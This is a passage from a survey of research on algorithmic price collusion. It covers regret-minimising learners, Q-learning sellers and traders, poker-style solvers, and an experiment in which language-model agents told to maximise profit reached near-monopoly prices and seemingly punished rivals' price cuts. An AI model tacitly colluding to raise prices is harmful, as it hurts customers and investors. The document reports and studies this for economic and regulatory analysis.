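Nisan and Zerah also simulated two standard external-regret minimisers in the market that Calvano and colleagues used to study Q-learning. One was multiplicative weights, which makes an action more likely the more it has earned. The other was follow the perturbed leader, which adds random noise to each action's past earnings and picks the action with the highest total. The sellers chose among 15 prices for a million steps. Prices settled at the competitive level with either method, while Q-learning reached collusive prices in the same market.

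To explain the difference, Nisan and Zerah define a class of learners that avoid empirically dominated actions. Let rˢ(a) be what action *a* would have earned in round *s*. Action *a* is δ-dominated by another action a′ up to round *t* if *a* did at least as well as a′ in no more than a fraction δ of the rounds so far (here δ is a small tolerance, not the discount factor):

|{s ≤ t : rˢ(a) ≥ rˢ(a′)}| ≤ δt.

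A learner is domination-avoiding if, for any small ε, there is some δ above zero such that in the long run it plays δ-dominated actions in at most a fraction ε of rounds, whatever its opponents do. This is a weak requirement, since it concerns only actions that have nearly always done worse than some particular alternative. The class includes the following methods:

| Learning rule | How it chooses |
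|---|---|
| Fictitious play | Picks the best reply to the rival's past actions, weighted by how often each occurred |
| Mean-based rules, including the two in the simulations | Rarely pick an action whose average past payoff is clearly below the best |
| Multiplicative weights with a shrinking learning rate | Gives later payoffs less weight than earlier ones |
| Swap-regret minimisers | Any rule whose swap regret per round goes to zero |
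| Contextual versions | Run a separate copy of one of these rules for each situation, such as each pair of last-round prices |

The proof eliminates prices one after another, as in Rawat's pricing game when sellers can charge any whole number from 1 to 6. A price of 6 always earns less than 5, so both learners eventually stop charging 6. A price of 5 earns as much as 4 against a rival charging 6, but less against a rival charging any lower price. Once 6 is gone, 5 earns less than 4 in nearly every round, so both learners drop it too. Among the low prices, 2 always earns more than 1, and 3 always earns more than 2. Once 1 and 2 are gone, 4 always earns more than 3. That leaves 4, the Nash equilibrium.

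Nisan and Zerah proved that domination-avoiding learners carry out this kind of elimination in any finite game, with any number of players. For two identical sellers in the market they simulated, it removes every price more than two price steps away from the competitive one. The result holds in the long run, but it doesn't limit how long high prices might last while the programs are learning.

The theorem does not cover Q-learning, because Q-learning values future situations as well as the current payoff. Suppose the market makers use Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.9, and each has learned that undercutting leads to narrow quotes from then on. Quoting wide is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. Undercutting is worth 1.8 now plus 0.9 × 2 for the future, or 3.6. The program therefore keeps quoting wide, even though undercutting would earn more in each round taken alone. A domination-avoiding learner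 cannot do this. Memory alone does not explain the difference, because contextual learners also remember past prices but still judge each price by what it earns in the current round.

### Where regret matching belongs

Nisan and Zerah's theorem appears to cover regret matching, the rule that CFR applies at each decision point, when the program treats every round as a separate game. They do not discuss regret matching or CFR. This is an inference from a standard bound, not a published result about pricing.

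The bound, as given by Gibson (2013), in *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, is that no action's total regret after *t* rounds exceeds Δ√(|A|t), where Δ is the range of payoffs and |A| the number of actions. Suppose that action *a* has earned γ less per round, on average, than some other action. Its total regret is then γt lower than the other action's, so

Rᵗ(a) ≤ Δ√(|A|t) − γt.

The second term grows faster than the first, so the total is negative once *t* exceeds Δ²|A|/γ². Regret matching gives an action with negative regret a probability of zero, as long as some other action has positive regret. For the market makers, Δ is 1.8, there are two actions, and quoting wide always earns at least 0.2 less than quoting tight, so the formula guarantees that they abandon wide quotes within 162 rounds. They actually do so after the first round, because with only two actions the worse one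 never accumulates positive regret. Regret matching counts as a mean-based rule because it drops any action whose average payoff falls clearly behind another's.

When no action has positive regret, the version of regret matching in *Analysis of Hannan Consistent Selection for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2018) picks uniformly at random, as CFR does, while the variant in *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* (2025) keeps its previous strategy. The difference matters little if the program knows exactly what every action would have earned and starts by mixing over all of them. In that case, at least one action has positive regret as soon as two actions earn different amounts. After that, the regrets added each round for the actions in use average to zero when weighted by their probabilities, so they cannot all be negative, and at least one total stays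 positive. A program that estimates payoffs only from the actions it has tried could again end up with no positive regrets and quote wide spreads at random for a while.

Gibson had already proved a similar result to explain why CFR produced winning programs for three-player poker. Regret matching eliminates strictly dominated strategies and those that become dominated once others are eliminated, and CFR does the same under certain conditions. Low external regret alone does not ensure this. Gibson gives a small game with a coarse correlated equilibrium in which one player takes a strictly dominated action a quarter of the time.

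"Regret matching" can refer to two different rules. *Uncoupled Learning Rules for Seeking Equilibria in Repeated Plays* (2013) describes Hart and Mas-Colell's original rule as using internal regret and leading to correlated equilibria, a narrower set than coarse correlated equilibria. CFR uses the external-regret version, so the stronger guarantee does not apply to it.

### Giving the solver the repeated game

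If a designer has the solver work on the repeated game, it has to compare plans for what to quote after every possible history. A quote that loses in every round can still be part of the best plan. With a discount factor of 0.9, grim trigger and a plan of always quoting narrow have these total values:

| | Rival uses grim trigger | Rival always quotes narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Uses grim trigger | 10, 10 | 1.8, 3.6 |
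| Always quotes narrow | 3.6, 1.8 | 2, 2 |

Neither plan dominates the other, and the game now has a collusive equilibrium as well as a competitive one. Suppose two copies of regret matching choose between these plans, starting with equal probabilities. Grim trigger earns 5.9 on average and always quoting narrow earns 2.8, so both copies switch to grim trigger after one round of self-play. Grim trigger is better whenever the rival uses it with a probability above about 3%. Regret matching moves towards whichever option earned more, so it settles on wide quotes here even though it abandoned them in the single-round game.

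That example favours collusion, because someone has already written the punishment into one of the two plans. CFR normally starts without a punishment plan, quoting at random after every history. The rival's future quotes then do not depend on what the solver does now, so undercutting does not reduce later profits. Quoting narrow gains 0.5 on average at every decision point, so CFR's first update makes both players quote narrow after every history, and neither then has a reason to change. In this small game, standard CFR never reaches the collusive equilibrium, even though one exists in the repeated game.

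The outcome could be different if the designer starts the solver from existing trading strategies or trains it against rivals that already punish undercutting. A solver that assumes its opponents' responses are fixed would quote wide against a rival that uses grim trigger. The horizon also matters. A repeated game with even a few hundred rounds has far too many histories for CFR to visit, so the designer has to shorten the game or restrict what the players remember. Shortening the game creates a last round, which favours narrow quotes unless the solver assigns a value to the position at the cut-off. Restricting memory breaks an assumption behind CFR's guarantee, which is that players never forget what they have seen and done.

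### High prices without threats

In the cases so far, sustained high prices have needed either a shared script or a punishment. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, found that high prices can arise without either. One seller commits to any algorithm that minimises external regret, and a second seller then optimises its profit against that algorithm. If the second seller does at least as well as it would by pricing at random, both sellers end up with a fixed share of monopoly profit, however finely the price scale is divided.

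In the basic model, two sellers have no costs, total demand is fixed, and all customers buy from the cheaper seller. The highest price, 1, is also the monopoly price. Each seller observes the probabilities with which the other chose its price, so the learner can calculate what any other price would have earned. The result also holds when the more expensive seller keeps some customers, as long as customers are sensitive enough to price.

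A version with continuous prices shows why the learner keeps its price high. Suppose the optimiser randomises its price each round so that it exceeds *p* with probability c/p, for any *p* from *c* up to 1, and equals 1 with probability *c*. The learner earns p × c/p = c at every price in that range, so a lower price brings in more customers but no more money. The optimiser can then adjust the probabilities slightly to make a price just below 1 the learner's best choice. The learner sells only when the optimiser charges 1, and earns about *c*. The optimiser sells in the other rounds and earns c ln(1/c), which is largest when c = 1/e. Each seller then makes about 0.37, and the average price is 2/e, or about 0.74 of the monopoly price.

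Arunachaleswaran and colleagues obtained the same figure numerically with up to 200 price levels, but proved a much smaller share, about 1% of monopoly profit for an optimiser that prices uniformly at random. They also showed that if the learner minimises swap regret, the two strategies form an approximate equilibrium, in which neither seller could gain much by switching algorithms. The optimiser cannot threaten the learner because it never reacts to what the learner does.

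This outcome does not fit Harrington's definition of collusion, which requires reward and punishment, but it is not a failure to learn either, because a better optimiser would have no reason to leave it. The combination is also plausible for poker-derived systems. A firm could train a solver against simulated rivals that adapt by minimising regret, freeze the resulting randomised strategy, and deploy it against real rivals. If the real rivals behaved like the simulated ones, the solver could keep prices high without having learned to punish. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved that two mean-based learners instead reach competitive prices in the basic model. By the argument above, this result should also apply to two copies of regret matching.

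### Why swap-regret minimisers are hard to exploit

A rival can exploit a mean-based learner by building up a misleading history. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, gives an example in which a leader chooses Up or Down and a learner chooses Left, Middle or Right. With the leader's payoff first and one constant set to 0.1, the game is:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
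|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The leader plays Up for 1,000 rounds and then Down for 1,000. After the first half, the learner's totals for Left, Middle and Right are 100, −1,000 and 0, so it is playing Left. Left then loses 1 per round and falls behind Right after 100 rounds. Middle is the best reply to Down, but its total is still about −900, so the learner plays Right for almost all the remaining rounds. The leader earns about 1,800, or 0.9 per round. If it had committed to any fixed mixture of Up and Down and let the learner reply optimally, it would have earned nothing.

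A swap-regret minimiser evaluates each action using the rounds in which it played that action. In the rounds when it plays Right, Middle would have earned 1 each time, and the earlier losses no longer count against Middle. It therefore switches to Middle, and the leader loses 2 per round. The general proof likewise uses the fact that each action must be close to the best reply to what the leader did in the rounds when the minimiser played it. The leader therefore earns little more than it could by committing to a fixed mixture, and the difference disappears as swap regret falls. Hartline notes that this can take a long time, and that games with several moves, such as poker, require a stronger condition.

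Regret matching lacks this protection. *Rationality of Learning Algorithms in Repeated Normal-Form Games* (2024) constructs games in which a player facing a regret matcher earns many times more by repeating one action than by also using regret matching. If a trading firm let a CFR-style program keep learning in the market, a rival might therefore be able to steer it. This could even make both firms more money, as in the pricing model.

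A learning rule that resists exploitation does not guarantee competitive prices. It limits the leader to what it could earn by committing to a fixed mixture of prices, but in the pricing model that is still about 37% of monopoly profit. Several researchers have proposed treating low swap regret as evidence of competitive behaviour, and this standard works best if every seller has to meet it.

### What defectors do to collusive prices

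Markets usually have more than two competitors, and some may not take part in any collusion. Collina and colleagues model N sellers with no costs and identical products, where the cheapest seller gets all the sales. The sellers' pricing programs start in an approximate equilibrium of the repeated game, possibly at the monopoly price. One seller then defects by switching to a strategy that minimises external regret, which the researchers use to model a person setting prices by hand.

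If the defector's profit was no higher than the median, the average price falls to the order of (1 + ln N)/N of the monopoly price, where N is the number of sellers. A collusive equilibrium must deter this seller from defecting, so the other programs' responses have to keep its profit after defection close to or below its original share. If prices stayed high, a regret minimiser would learn to undercut them and earn more than that. The price therefore has to fall, though not necessarily to the competitive level. Collina and colleagues constructed equilibria in which it remains at about 0.85 of the monopoly price with two sellers and 0.33 with ten.

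Prices fall much faster when several sellers minimise regret. With M of them, the average price cannot exceed about M / eᴹ⁻¹ of the monopoly price in the long run, whatever the other sellers do:

| Sellers minimising regret | Highest average price (monopoly = 1) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.09 |

If the model's assumptions held, a handful of independent regret minimisers would leave little room for collusion in a heavily traded share with many competing market makers. A thinly traded share with two or three market makers would be more vulnerable.

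The result for a single defector has two exceptions. A defection by the most profitable seller may leave prices almost unchanged, because the equilibrium can rely on threats that the other sellers direct mainly at one another. Prices can also stay near the monopoly level, with any number of sellers, if the remaining programs can identify which seller defected and how, and form a new equilibrium around that seller. A frozen solver could form that new equilibrium only if its training had covered such a defection, while one that kept learning could adjust afterward.

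## Simulations of sellers: how Q-learning agents come to charge high prices

Q-learning settled on much higher prices in the simulated market where Nisan and Zerah's no-regret learners settled on competitive ones. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) built that market in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* and examined both the prices and the strategies behind them. The market has become the standard test for pricing algorithms, though researchers still disagree about what the original result means.

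### The market and the learning rule

Two sellers offer similar products and set their prices simultaneously in each round. Seller *i* sells

qᵢ = e^(4(2 − pᵢ)) / [ e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1 ]

units, where the 1 represents customers who buy from neither seller. A unit costs 1 to make, so the seller's profit is (pᵢ − 1)qᵢ. In the single-round Nash equilibrium, both charge about 1.47 and earn 0.223 each. A monopolist that owned both products would charge about 1.92 and earn 0.337 on each.

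The programs choose among 15 evenly spaced prices from 1.43 to 1.97. They remember only the two prices from the previous round, which gives 225 possible situations and 3,375 table entries, one for each price in each situation. In round *t*, a program picks a random price with probability e^(−βt). Calvano and colleagues set β to 0.000004 in their main experiment, so this probability is still 67% after 100,000 rounds but only 2% after a million. A program tries each table entry about 20 times through random exploration alone. The learning rate α is 0.15 and the discount factor δ is 0.95.

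Suppose both sellers charged 1.78 in the last round. Charging 1.78 for ever earns 0.323 per round, which is worth 0.323 / 0.05 = 6.46 in total, and one program's table has this value for charging 1.78 again. Its estimate for charging 1.62 is slightly higher, at 6.48, so it undercuts and earns 0.355. It is now in a situation where it last charged 1.62 and its rival 1.78. Suppose its best estimate there is only 6.20, because the rival has usually cut its own price next. The Q-learning update gives

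0.85 × 6.48 + 0.15 × (0.355 + 0.95 × 6.20) = 6.44.

The next time both have charged 1.78, the program will therefore stay at 1.78. Its table's low estimate for the situation that follows a price cut is enough to discourage the cut, even though the table contains no explicit rule about retaliation.

### How much the sellers gained

Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each set of parameters. They stopped a session when neither program's preferred price had changed in any of the 225 situations for 100,000 rounds. They measured the outcome by the profit gain,

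Δ = (π − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ),

where π is the average profit per seller, πᴺ the Nash profit and πᴹ the monopoly profit. Δ is 0 when sellers compete fully and 1 when they earn as much as a monopolist. It averaged 85% in the main experiment, or about 0.32 per seller per round. The two sellers charged the same constant price in only 28% of sessions. In the others they charged different prices or moved through a repeating cycle, usually of two rounds.

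Two control experiments suggest that the programs had learned something about the future. Without memory of past prices, they earned little more than the competitive profit. The same happened when they discounted the future heavily:

| Change to the main experiment | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| None | 85% |
| Discount factor of 0.35 | 16% |
| Three sellers | 64% |
| Four sellers | 56% |
| One seller's cost cut by half | 76% |
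| Random changes in demand | 80% (small), 70% (large) |
| One seller enters and leaves at random | below 60% |
| 100 possible prices | 70% |

The 16% is close to zero in practice, because sellers restricted to 15 prices would gain about 12% just by rounding the Nash price up. Random entry reduced collusion the most, which matters for markets where traders come and go.

### The deviation test

Calvano and colleagues then ran a deviation test. They forced one seller to cut its price for a single round, then let both programs go back to setting prices from their learned tables.

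In pairs that had settled on 1.78, the rival responded by cutting its price by about 13%, to around 1.54, whatever the size of the forced cut. The first seller then priced just above its rival, which meant raising its price after a large forced cut and lowering it further after a small one. Both sellers then climbed back to 1.78, usually within five to seven rounds. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases and cost the first seller 3–4% of its discounted profits on average.

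None of the programs learned grim trigger. Calvano and colleagues explain that during training one program would soon have cut its price at random, and grim trigger would then have kept both prices low. They interpret the temporary price war as punishment, citing the response to small cuts as evidence. If prices were only returning to a stable level, a cut from 1.78 to 1.74 should not first lead both sellers to drop to about 1.55.

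In about half the sessions, each program's strategy was the best reply to its rival's in the situations that actually occurred. The average loss from imperfect replies was 0.2%. The programs almost never had best replies for all 225 possible situations.

### Punishment or untested alternatives

High prices can also persist because the programs never properly test other prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso review several studies that make this case. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that short-sighted programs reach competitive prices if they also update their estimates for prices they did not charge. Abada and Lambin likewise attribute high prices to poor exploration. Den Boer and colleagues showed that strategies can pass the deviation test without being an equilibrium or a punishment scheme. A proper test would have to check every possible deviation. Den Boer and colleagues did this for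 a market with two prices, but with 15 prices there are too many strategies to list.

Calvano and colleagues responded in a later paper by distinguishing genuine from spurious collusion. Collusion is spurious if the sellers keep prices high because they have not learned that a cut would raise their profit. This can happen when every estimate starts far too high. In the 2020 experiments, programs that started this way and never explored at random colluded almost perfectly. Calvano and colleagues classify such high prices as spurious collusion. They classify the high prices in the main experiment as genuine collusion because those prices pass the deviation test and fall when the sellers give less weight to future profit.

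The audit by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso is the most thorough challenge to that classification. They got around den Boer's counting problem by freezing one program. Its rival then faces a fixed environment of 225 situations, and a standard calculation finds the rival's best plan exactly. At least one seller had a profitable deviation in 1,023 of the 1,024 pairs, and the best deviation raised profits by 17.5%.

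That seems to contradict the 0.2% loss reported in 2020. As Lopes de Moraes and De Losso understand it, the earlier measure lets a seller change one price and then return to its old table. The new one lets the seller change its whole plan, for example by undercutting again after seeing the response. They also used a shorter training procedure, which accounts for some of the difference. When they retrained a small sample of five pairs using the original stopping rule, the best deviation still gained 10.4%.

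The return to high prices is also weaker evidence of cooperation than it looks. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs, the two tables led back to the same price or cycle from all 225 situations, so prices would have recovered after any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues saw this in 92% of their sessions and interpreted it as the sellers restarting cooperation. But tables filled with random numbers also returned to their earlier prices in 70% of trials, though they took about 14 rounds, compared with five for trained pairs.

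Lopes de Moraes and De Losso blame the way exploration fades. As the programs explore less, they visit only a few situations around their usual prices, and the rest of the table keeps its starting values or is based on a few samples. This would explain why rivals also cut their prices after a forced price rise, which Epivent and Lambin had found earlier. It does not fully explain why the untested responses are so often low prices.

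The disagreement affects what regulators could do. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) treats the learned strategies as a full system of punishments and proposes to prevent collusion by removing it. If sellers keep prices high mainly because they never try the profitable deviations, removing the punishments might change little. In that case, more exploration might help. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* cites a study in which Q-learning sellers that explored enough did not collude.

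Firms might choose to explore more than is good for them as a group. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) simulated 1,600 combinations of exploration rates for two Q-learning sellers. In one equilibrium of the game where each firm picks its own rate, both explored more than would maximise their joint profit.

### Learning time and training choices

Calvano and colleagues' programs took 850,000 rounds on average to settle when the parameters were in the middle of the tested range. With one price change every five minutes, that is about eight years. A firm would also lose money while its program tried bad prices. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, list this slow and costly learning as one of two barriers to using such programs, citing den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel among others. The other barrier is that competitors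 could easily exploit the programs.

Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise long before learning is complete, and that firms can train their programs offline, where a session takes a few seconds of computing. They add that millions of interactions can take place in financial markets within days or hours. They do not apply their results directly to those markets, where supply and demand work differently and individual firms usually have less power over prices. Even a small effect on prices could still bring large profits there. They also reply that a trained program leaves rivals very little to exploit, but the profitable deviations found in 2026 suggest otherwise.

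The average profit gain stayed between 70% and 90% across 10,000 combinations of the learning parameters α and β. The results depend more on the number of prices and how the programs are trained. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso report how far prices rise from the Nash to the monopoly level, which gives lower figures than the profit gain because profit flattens out near the monopoly price. With 15 prices, they found prices 67% of the way up. By the demand formula above, a steady price at that level corresponds to a profit gain of about 87%, close to Calvano and colleagues' result. With 100 prices, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found prices only 24% of the way up, equivalent to a profit gain of about 37%, while Calvano and colleagues had found 70%.

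Calvano and colleagues trained their programs until each session settled, while Lopes de Moraes and De Losso stopped after two million rounds and restarted from random prices every 10,000 rounds. If training choices like these can halve the measured collusion, the exact percentages are a poor guide to what a commercial system would do.

### When separately trained sellers meet

A firm that trains its program offline can't train it against its real competitors. To test how trained programs perform against unfamiliar rivals, Calvano and colleagues split up trained pairs and matched each program with one it hadn't trained against. The programs kept learning but no longer explored at random. Their profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered to somewhat below its original level in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

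Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, froze the programs as well, in a similar market with 20 prices. They trained many pairs under identical conditions except for the random numbers used, then exchanged partners. The earlier result from Lopes de Moraes and De Losso is in the table for comparison, with their price measure converted to an approximate profit gain:

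| Study | Learning after the exchange | Profit gain with training partner | Profit gain with a stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calvano and colleagues | Yes | 85% | About 20% at first |
| Eschenbaum and colleagues | No | 70–87% | About 0 |
| Lopes de Moraes and De Losso | No | About 87% | About 21% |

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found the same collapse when they matched sellers from different pairs that had settled on the same price, so a difference in usual prices doesn't explain it. The sellers differed in how they reacted to unfamiliar prices. Each program had learned to fit one partner's reactions, so two programs trained with different partners could not return to a high price, even if both had been charging it before.

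Eschenbaum and colleagues found that collusion did not return while the programs played with learning turned off, however long they played. It largely returned when the programs kept learning, but so slowly that the researchers doubt a firm could rely on it. When the researchers matched programs with a rival whose costs differed from the training partner's, the profit gain fell by 72% on average.

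When Eschenbaum and colleagues let each program see only its own last price and not its rival's, the programs still learned to charge high prices in some markets, mainly those with higher costs. Pairing them with a new rival made almost no difference to those prices. The researchers conclude that regulators should worry about firms coordinating on how they design their algorithms. But a seller that cannot see its rival's price cannot punish a price cut, so these high prices are not collusion in Harrington's sense. A rival that optimised properly could undercut them without facing retaliation.

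Calvano and colleagues point out that almost everything a program learns through self-play in a zero-sum board game is useful against a new opponent. In pricing, however, success depends on coordinating with the other player, and different pairs coordinate in different ways. A frozen poker-style solver that meets unfamiliar rivals is therefore in the same position as the strangers in these experiments.

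### Faster learners and language models

Q-learning is slow partly because each round changes only one table entry. Methods that use a neural network or another smooth function can adjust the estimates for many similar situations at once. In Frick's simulations, a more modern method also learned to retaliate. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso say that most of their tests would work on neural-network sellers, but they studied only sellers that use tables.

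Language models need no training in the market. Fish and colleagues put two copies of GPT-4 in the market that Calvano and colleagues designed, for 300 rounds at a time. In each round, each model received its production cost, a price ceiling, the prices from up to 100 previous rounds, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself in the previous round. It was not told the demand formula or that its competitor was a program. The instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion or retaliation.

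Fish and colleagues tested two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. One version repeated that the goal was profit, and the other mentioned that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales volume. Prices ended up above the competitive level with both, but the first version led to higher prices and brought the two sellers close to monopoly profits. Some prices were above the monopoly level, so the models were not simply finding the best joint price. In the August 2026 version of the paper, they report that the results also hold for GPT-5.2, for noisy or unequal demand, and for sellers that use different algorithms.

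Fish and colleagues rewound the simulations to an early round, replaced a model's notes with a sentence advising it to avoid price wars, and let it choose again. The model then set a substantially higher price, which shows that such notes affect prices. But only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the models' plans mentioned price wars, so such notes may explain only a small part of the high prices in the original simulations.

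Fish and colleagues also found that a model tended to lower its price after its rival did, and that this effect faded over several rounds. That fits a reward-and-punishment strategy, but a seller that simply followed its rival's price would produce much the same pattern. Neither analysis shows whether undercutting would have been profitable.

*Institutional AI* (2026) describes related behaviour in a 2024 study, in which firms run by language models with memory divided the market between them by specialising in different goods, without communicating directly.

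These experiments make the stranger tests less reassuring. The models had never trained together in this market, yet they reached high prices within 300 rounds. This may be because they apply the same general knowledge of business in every market, including the idea that price wars hurt both sides. Fish and colleagues say it is still unclear what in the models' training causes the behaviour. A solver trained only by self-play would lack this shared knowledge, but a firm could introduce it by letting a language model guide the solver or set its goals.

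### What a solver would need

The high prices in Calvano and colleagues' main experiment depended on the agents' memory of past prices and the weight they placed on future profits. A poker-style solver has neither unless its designer models the game as repeated. Even with repetition included, CFR moved directly to narrow quotes in the small market-making game when it started from random play.

If training instead started from strategies that already punish undercutting, CFR should find most of the profitable deviations that the Q-learning sellers missed, because it keeps evaluating actions that a player has stopped taking.

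CFR doesn't update a player's strategy in situations that the other player's choices never lead to, so once one seller never undercuts, CFR stops revising the rival's response to undercutting. A punishment for undercutting could therefore stay in the strategy even if carrying it out would hurt the punisher. It would still deter the copy the solver trained against, since that copy's calculations take the response as given. A competitor's program that had never encountered the punishment in training might undercut anyway, and the solver, which is no longer learning, would then carry out the costly response.

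## Simulations of traders: collusion among learning agents in financial markets

The sellers in Calvano and colleagues' study could see each other's last price. Traders on an exchange usually see only the market price, which reflects a rival's orders together with everyone else's. Their ability to collude therefore depends partly on how much that price reveals about their rivals' actions. Dou and colleagues studied this by putting Q-learning programs into a version of Kyle's market.

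### Two traders with the same information

In each period, agents trade a new short-lived contract, such as an option about to expire. Two informed traders learn its true value, *v*, and decide how much to buy or sell without seeing each other's orders. Noise traders submit a random order. "Information-insensitive" investors compare the price only with its long-run average and buy more the further it falls below that average. These could be pension funds hedging a risk, or retail investors betting that prices will reverse. A market maker sees the combined order of the informed and noise traders and sets a price, *p*. It tries to keep its inventory small and the price close to the contract's value.

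An informed trader who buys *x* contracts earns (v − p)x, and each purchase raises the price for both traders. Suppose the contract is worth $12 more than average, there is no noise trading, and each contract bought raises the price by $1. The profits from buying three or four contracts are below, in dollars, with the row trader's profit first.

| | Rival buys 3 | Rival buys 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Buys 3 | 18, 18 | 15, 20 |
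| Buys 4 | 20, 15 | 16, 16 |

If both traders buy four contracts, the price rises by $8, which leaves a profit of $4 on each contract. Buying four each is the Nash equilibrium of a single round. Traders in this market collude by trading less on what they know. In a cartel, each would buy three contracts and earn 12.5% more.

The programs used the same update rule as the simulated sellers. Each based its order on the last price, the last contract's value and the current contract's value. With 31 price levels, 10 possible values for each contract and 15 order sizes, each program's table had 46,500 entries. The market maker adapted too, by fitting its pricing rule to the latest 10,000 periods.

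Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each market and waited until no strategy had changed for a million periods. This took between 20 million and 50 billion periods. At one trade a second around the clock, that is about eight months to nearly 1,600 years.

### Low noise: punishment through the price

When there was very little noise trading and many information-insensitive investors, the programs' profits were on average about 75% of the way from the competitive level to that of a perfect cartel, or about 10% above the competitive level. Three tests support the interpretation that the programs had learned price-trigger strategies.

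In one test, the researchers added an unexpected noise order after training, which moved the price against the informed traders. An order equal to 0.25% of a trader's usual order had no effect on what the programs did next. Orders equal to 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% led both programs to trade more aggressively in the next period, by similar amounts, and slightly more aggressively in the period after that. Once the price move crossed a threshold, its size hardly affected the response. The programs reacted even though neither had broken the pattern, because they could not tell a noise order from a rival's.

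The researchers also tested a deviation by forcing one program to trade more aggressively for a single period. It gained at the other's expense. In the next period, both programs traded aggressively and earned less than usual. When the researchers trained programs that could not see the last price, the profit gain fell to zero.

Dou and colleagues explain how programs that know nothing about their rivals could learn this. Large orders earn the most while the rival is still trading at random. Once the programs explore less, both place large orders, profits fall, and so do their estimates of the profit from large orders. Through occasional experiments, they then learn that small orders do better after a moderate price move. If both place small orders, the next price move is also moderate, so they keep placing small orders and their estimate for those orders keeps rising. After a strong price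 move, they still estimate that large orders are best, and placing them acts as the punishment.

In numerical tests, Dou and colleagues found that no small change to a program's strategy would have raised its profits. A complete change of strategy might still have done so, as with the sellers that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso audited. Dou and colleagues also acknowledge that the learned strategies do not fully meet the theoretical standard for credible punishment.

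A more serious limit is that collusion through price triggers needs a market with very little noise trading. By the model's formulas, a typical informed order was about 100 contracts, while the standard deviation of noise trading was 0.1. Price triggers explained most of the collusion until that standard deviation reached about 3, and they had largely disappeared by about 20, which is still well below the size of one informed trader's order. Dou and colleagues also proved that even fully rational traders cannot sustain price-trigger collusion if noise is high enough. Two firms would struggle to monitor each other this way in a busy share, where many other traders' orders move the price.

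### High noise: giving up on good trades

The profit gain was also large when noise was high, but for a different reason. Suppose noise traders in the $12 example randomly buy or sell ten contracts, which moves the price by $10. An order for three contracts gains or loses an extra $30, and an order for four an extra $40. The advantage of buying four instead of three is only $1 or $2, so a program can easily miss it.

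If a few large orders happen to lose money, the program lowers its estimate of their value and stops placing them, so it has little chance to correct an estimate that is too low. If large orders happen to make money, the program keeps placing them and its estimate returns to a realistic level. As a result, only the errors that favour small orders persist, an effect Dou and colleagues call over-pruning.

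More practice does not fully solve the problem, because the program always gives its latest result the same weight, set by the learning rate. At the rate of 0.01 used in the experiments, its estimate of the immediate profit from buying four contracts would keep varying with a standard deviation of about $2.80, however many times it tried the trade, which is more than the difference it needs to detect. An earlier version of the paper reports that collusive profits in noisy markets rise as programs give more weight to recent results.

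In the deviation test here, the program that the researchers forced to trade aggressively again gained at its rival's expense, but this time the rival did not react, and the first program went back to small orders. Both programs were passing up profits they could have taken without being punished.

More noise weakens price-trigger collusion and strengthens over-pruning, so the profit gain is highest when noise is either very low or very high. Giving more weight to future profits increases price-trigger collusion but has little effect on over-pruning. When there are few information-insensitive investors, only over-pruning occurs, whatever the noise level. The market maker then concentrates on setting an accurate price, so informed traders must hide what they know, and the price carries little information about their orders.

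### Who loses, and what happens to prices

In the low-noise market, each informed trader earned about 54 per period, and the information-insensitive investors lost about 108. Most of that loss would have occurred without collusion, since two competing traders would have earned about 49 each according to the model's formulas.

When the standard deviation of noise trading was 100, the informed traders again earned about 54 each. Of their combined profit, 88 came from information-insensitive investors and 20 from noise traders. When the standard deviation was 250, the noise traders lost about 125 and the information-insensitive investors gained about 16. Market makers roughly broke even in all three cases. In Wharton's interview with two of the researchers, *AI-Powered Collusion in Financial Markets*, Goldstein suggests that regulators could use such results to decide which investors most need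 protection.

Collusion can increase pricing errors by a much larger percentage than it increases profits. In the $12 example, competition leaves the price $4 below the contract's value, while a cartel leaves it $6 below. The traders earn 12.5% more, but the pricing error grows by 50%. Dou and colleagues measure how informative prices are by comparing the variance of informed orders with that of noise orders. A full cartel of two would cut this measure by 44%, because each order is a quarter smaller. In the simulations, more collusion went with less informative prices, larger pricing errors and lower liquidity (noise orders moved the market maker's position more), whether price triggers or over-pruning caused the collusion.

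### Objections to the study

Aaron Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion", which by Brown's count appears in some form 322 times in the Wharton paper. Brown argues that collusion requires a secret agreement, yet the paper's abstract rules out any agreement, communication or intent.

The paper defines collusion by behaviour, though it notes that legal definitions usually emphasise intent. Under its definition, traders collude if they earn more than they would in the single-round Nash equilibrium and each could make a short-term gain by deviating, at the others' expense. The low-noise results also fit Harrington's definition, because the programs punish deviations. Brown's complaint is harder to dismiss for the high-noise results, because two traders who had simply failed to notice a better trade would meet the paper's definition.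 Dou and colleagues acknowledge that over-pruning may not count as collusion in Calvano and colleagues' terminology, but they argue that it matters just as much because it does similar damage to the market.

Hao Yang, the discussant of the paper by Dou and colleagues at a workshop on AI in finance, questioned whether the experiments resemble real trading and whether a firm would train a program offline for so long. Training in the live market is expensive, conditions change from one episode to the next, and there may not be enough data. Yang also asked whether behaviour that matches economic theory shows that the programs have "learned" its principles.

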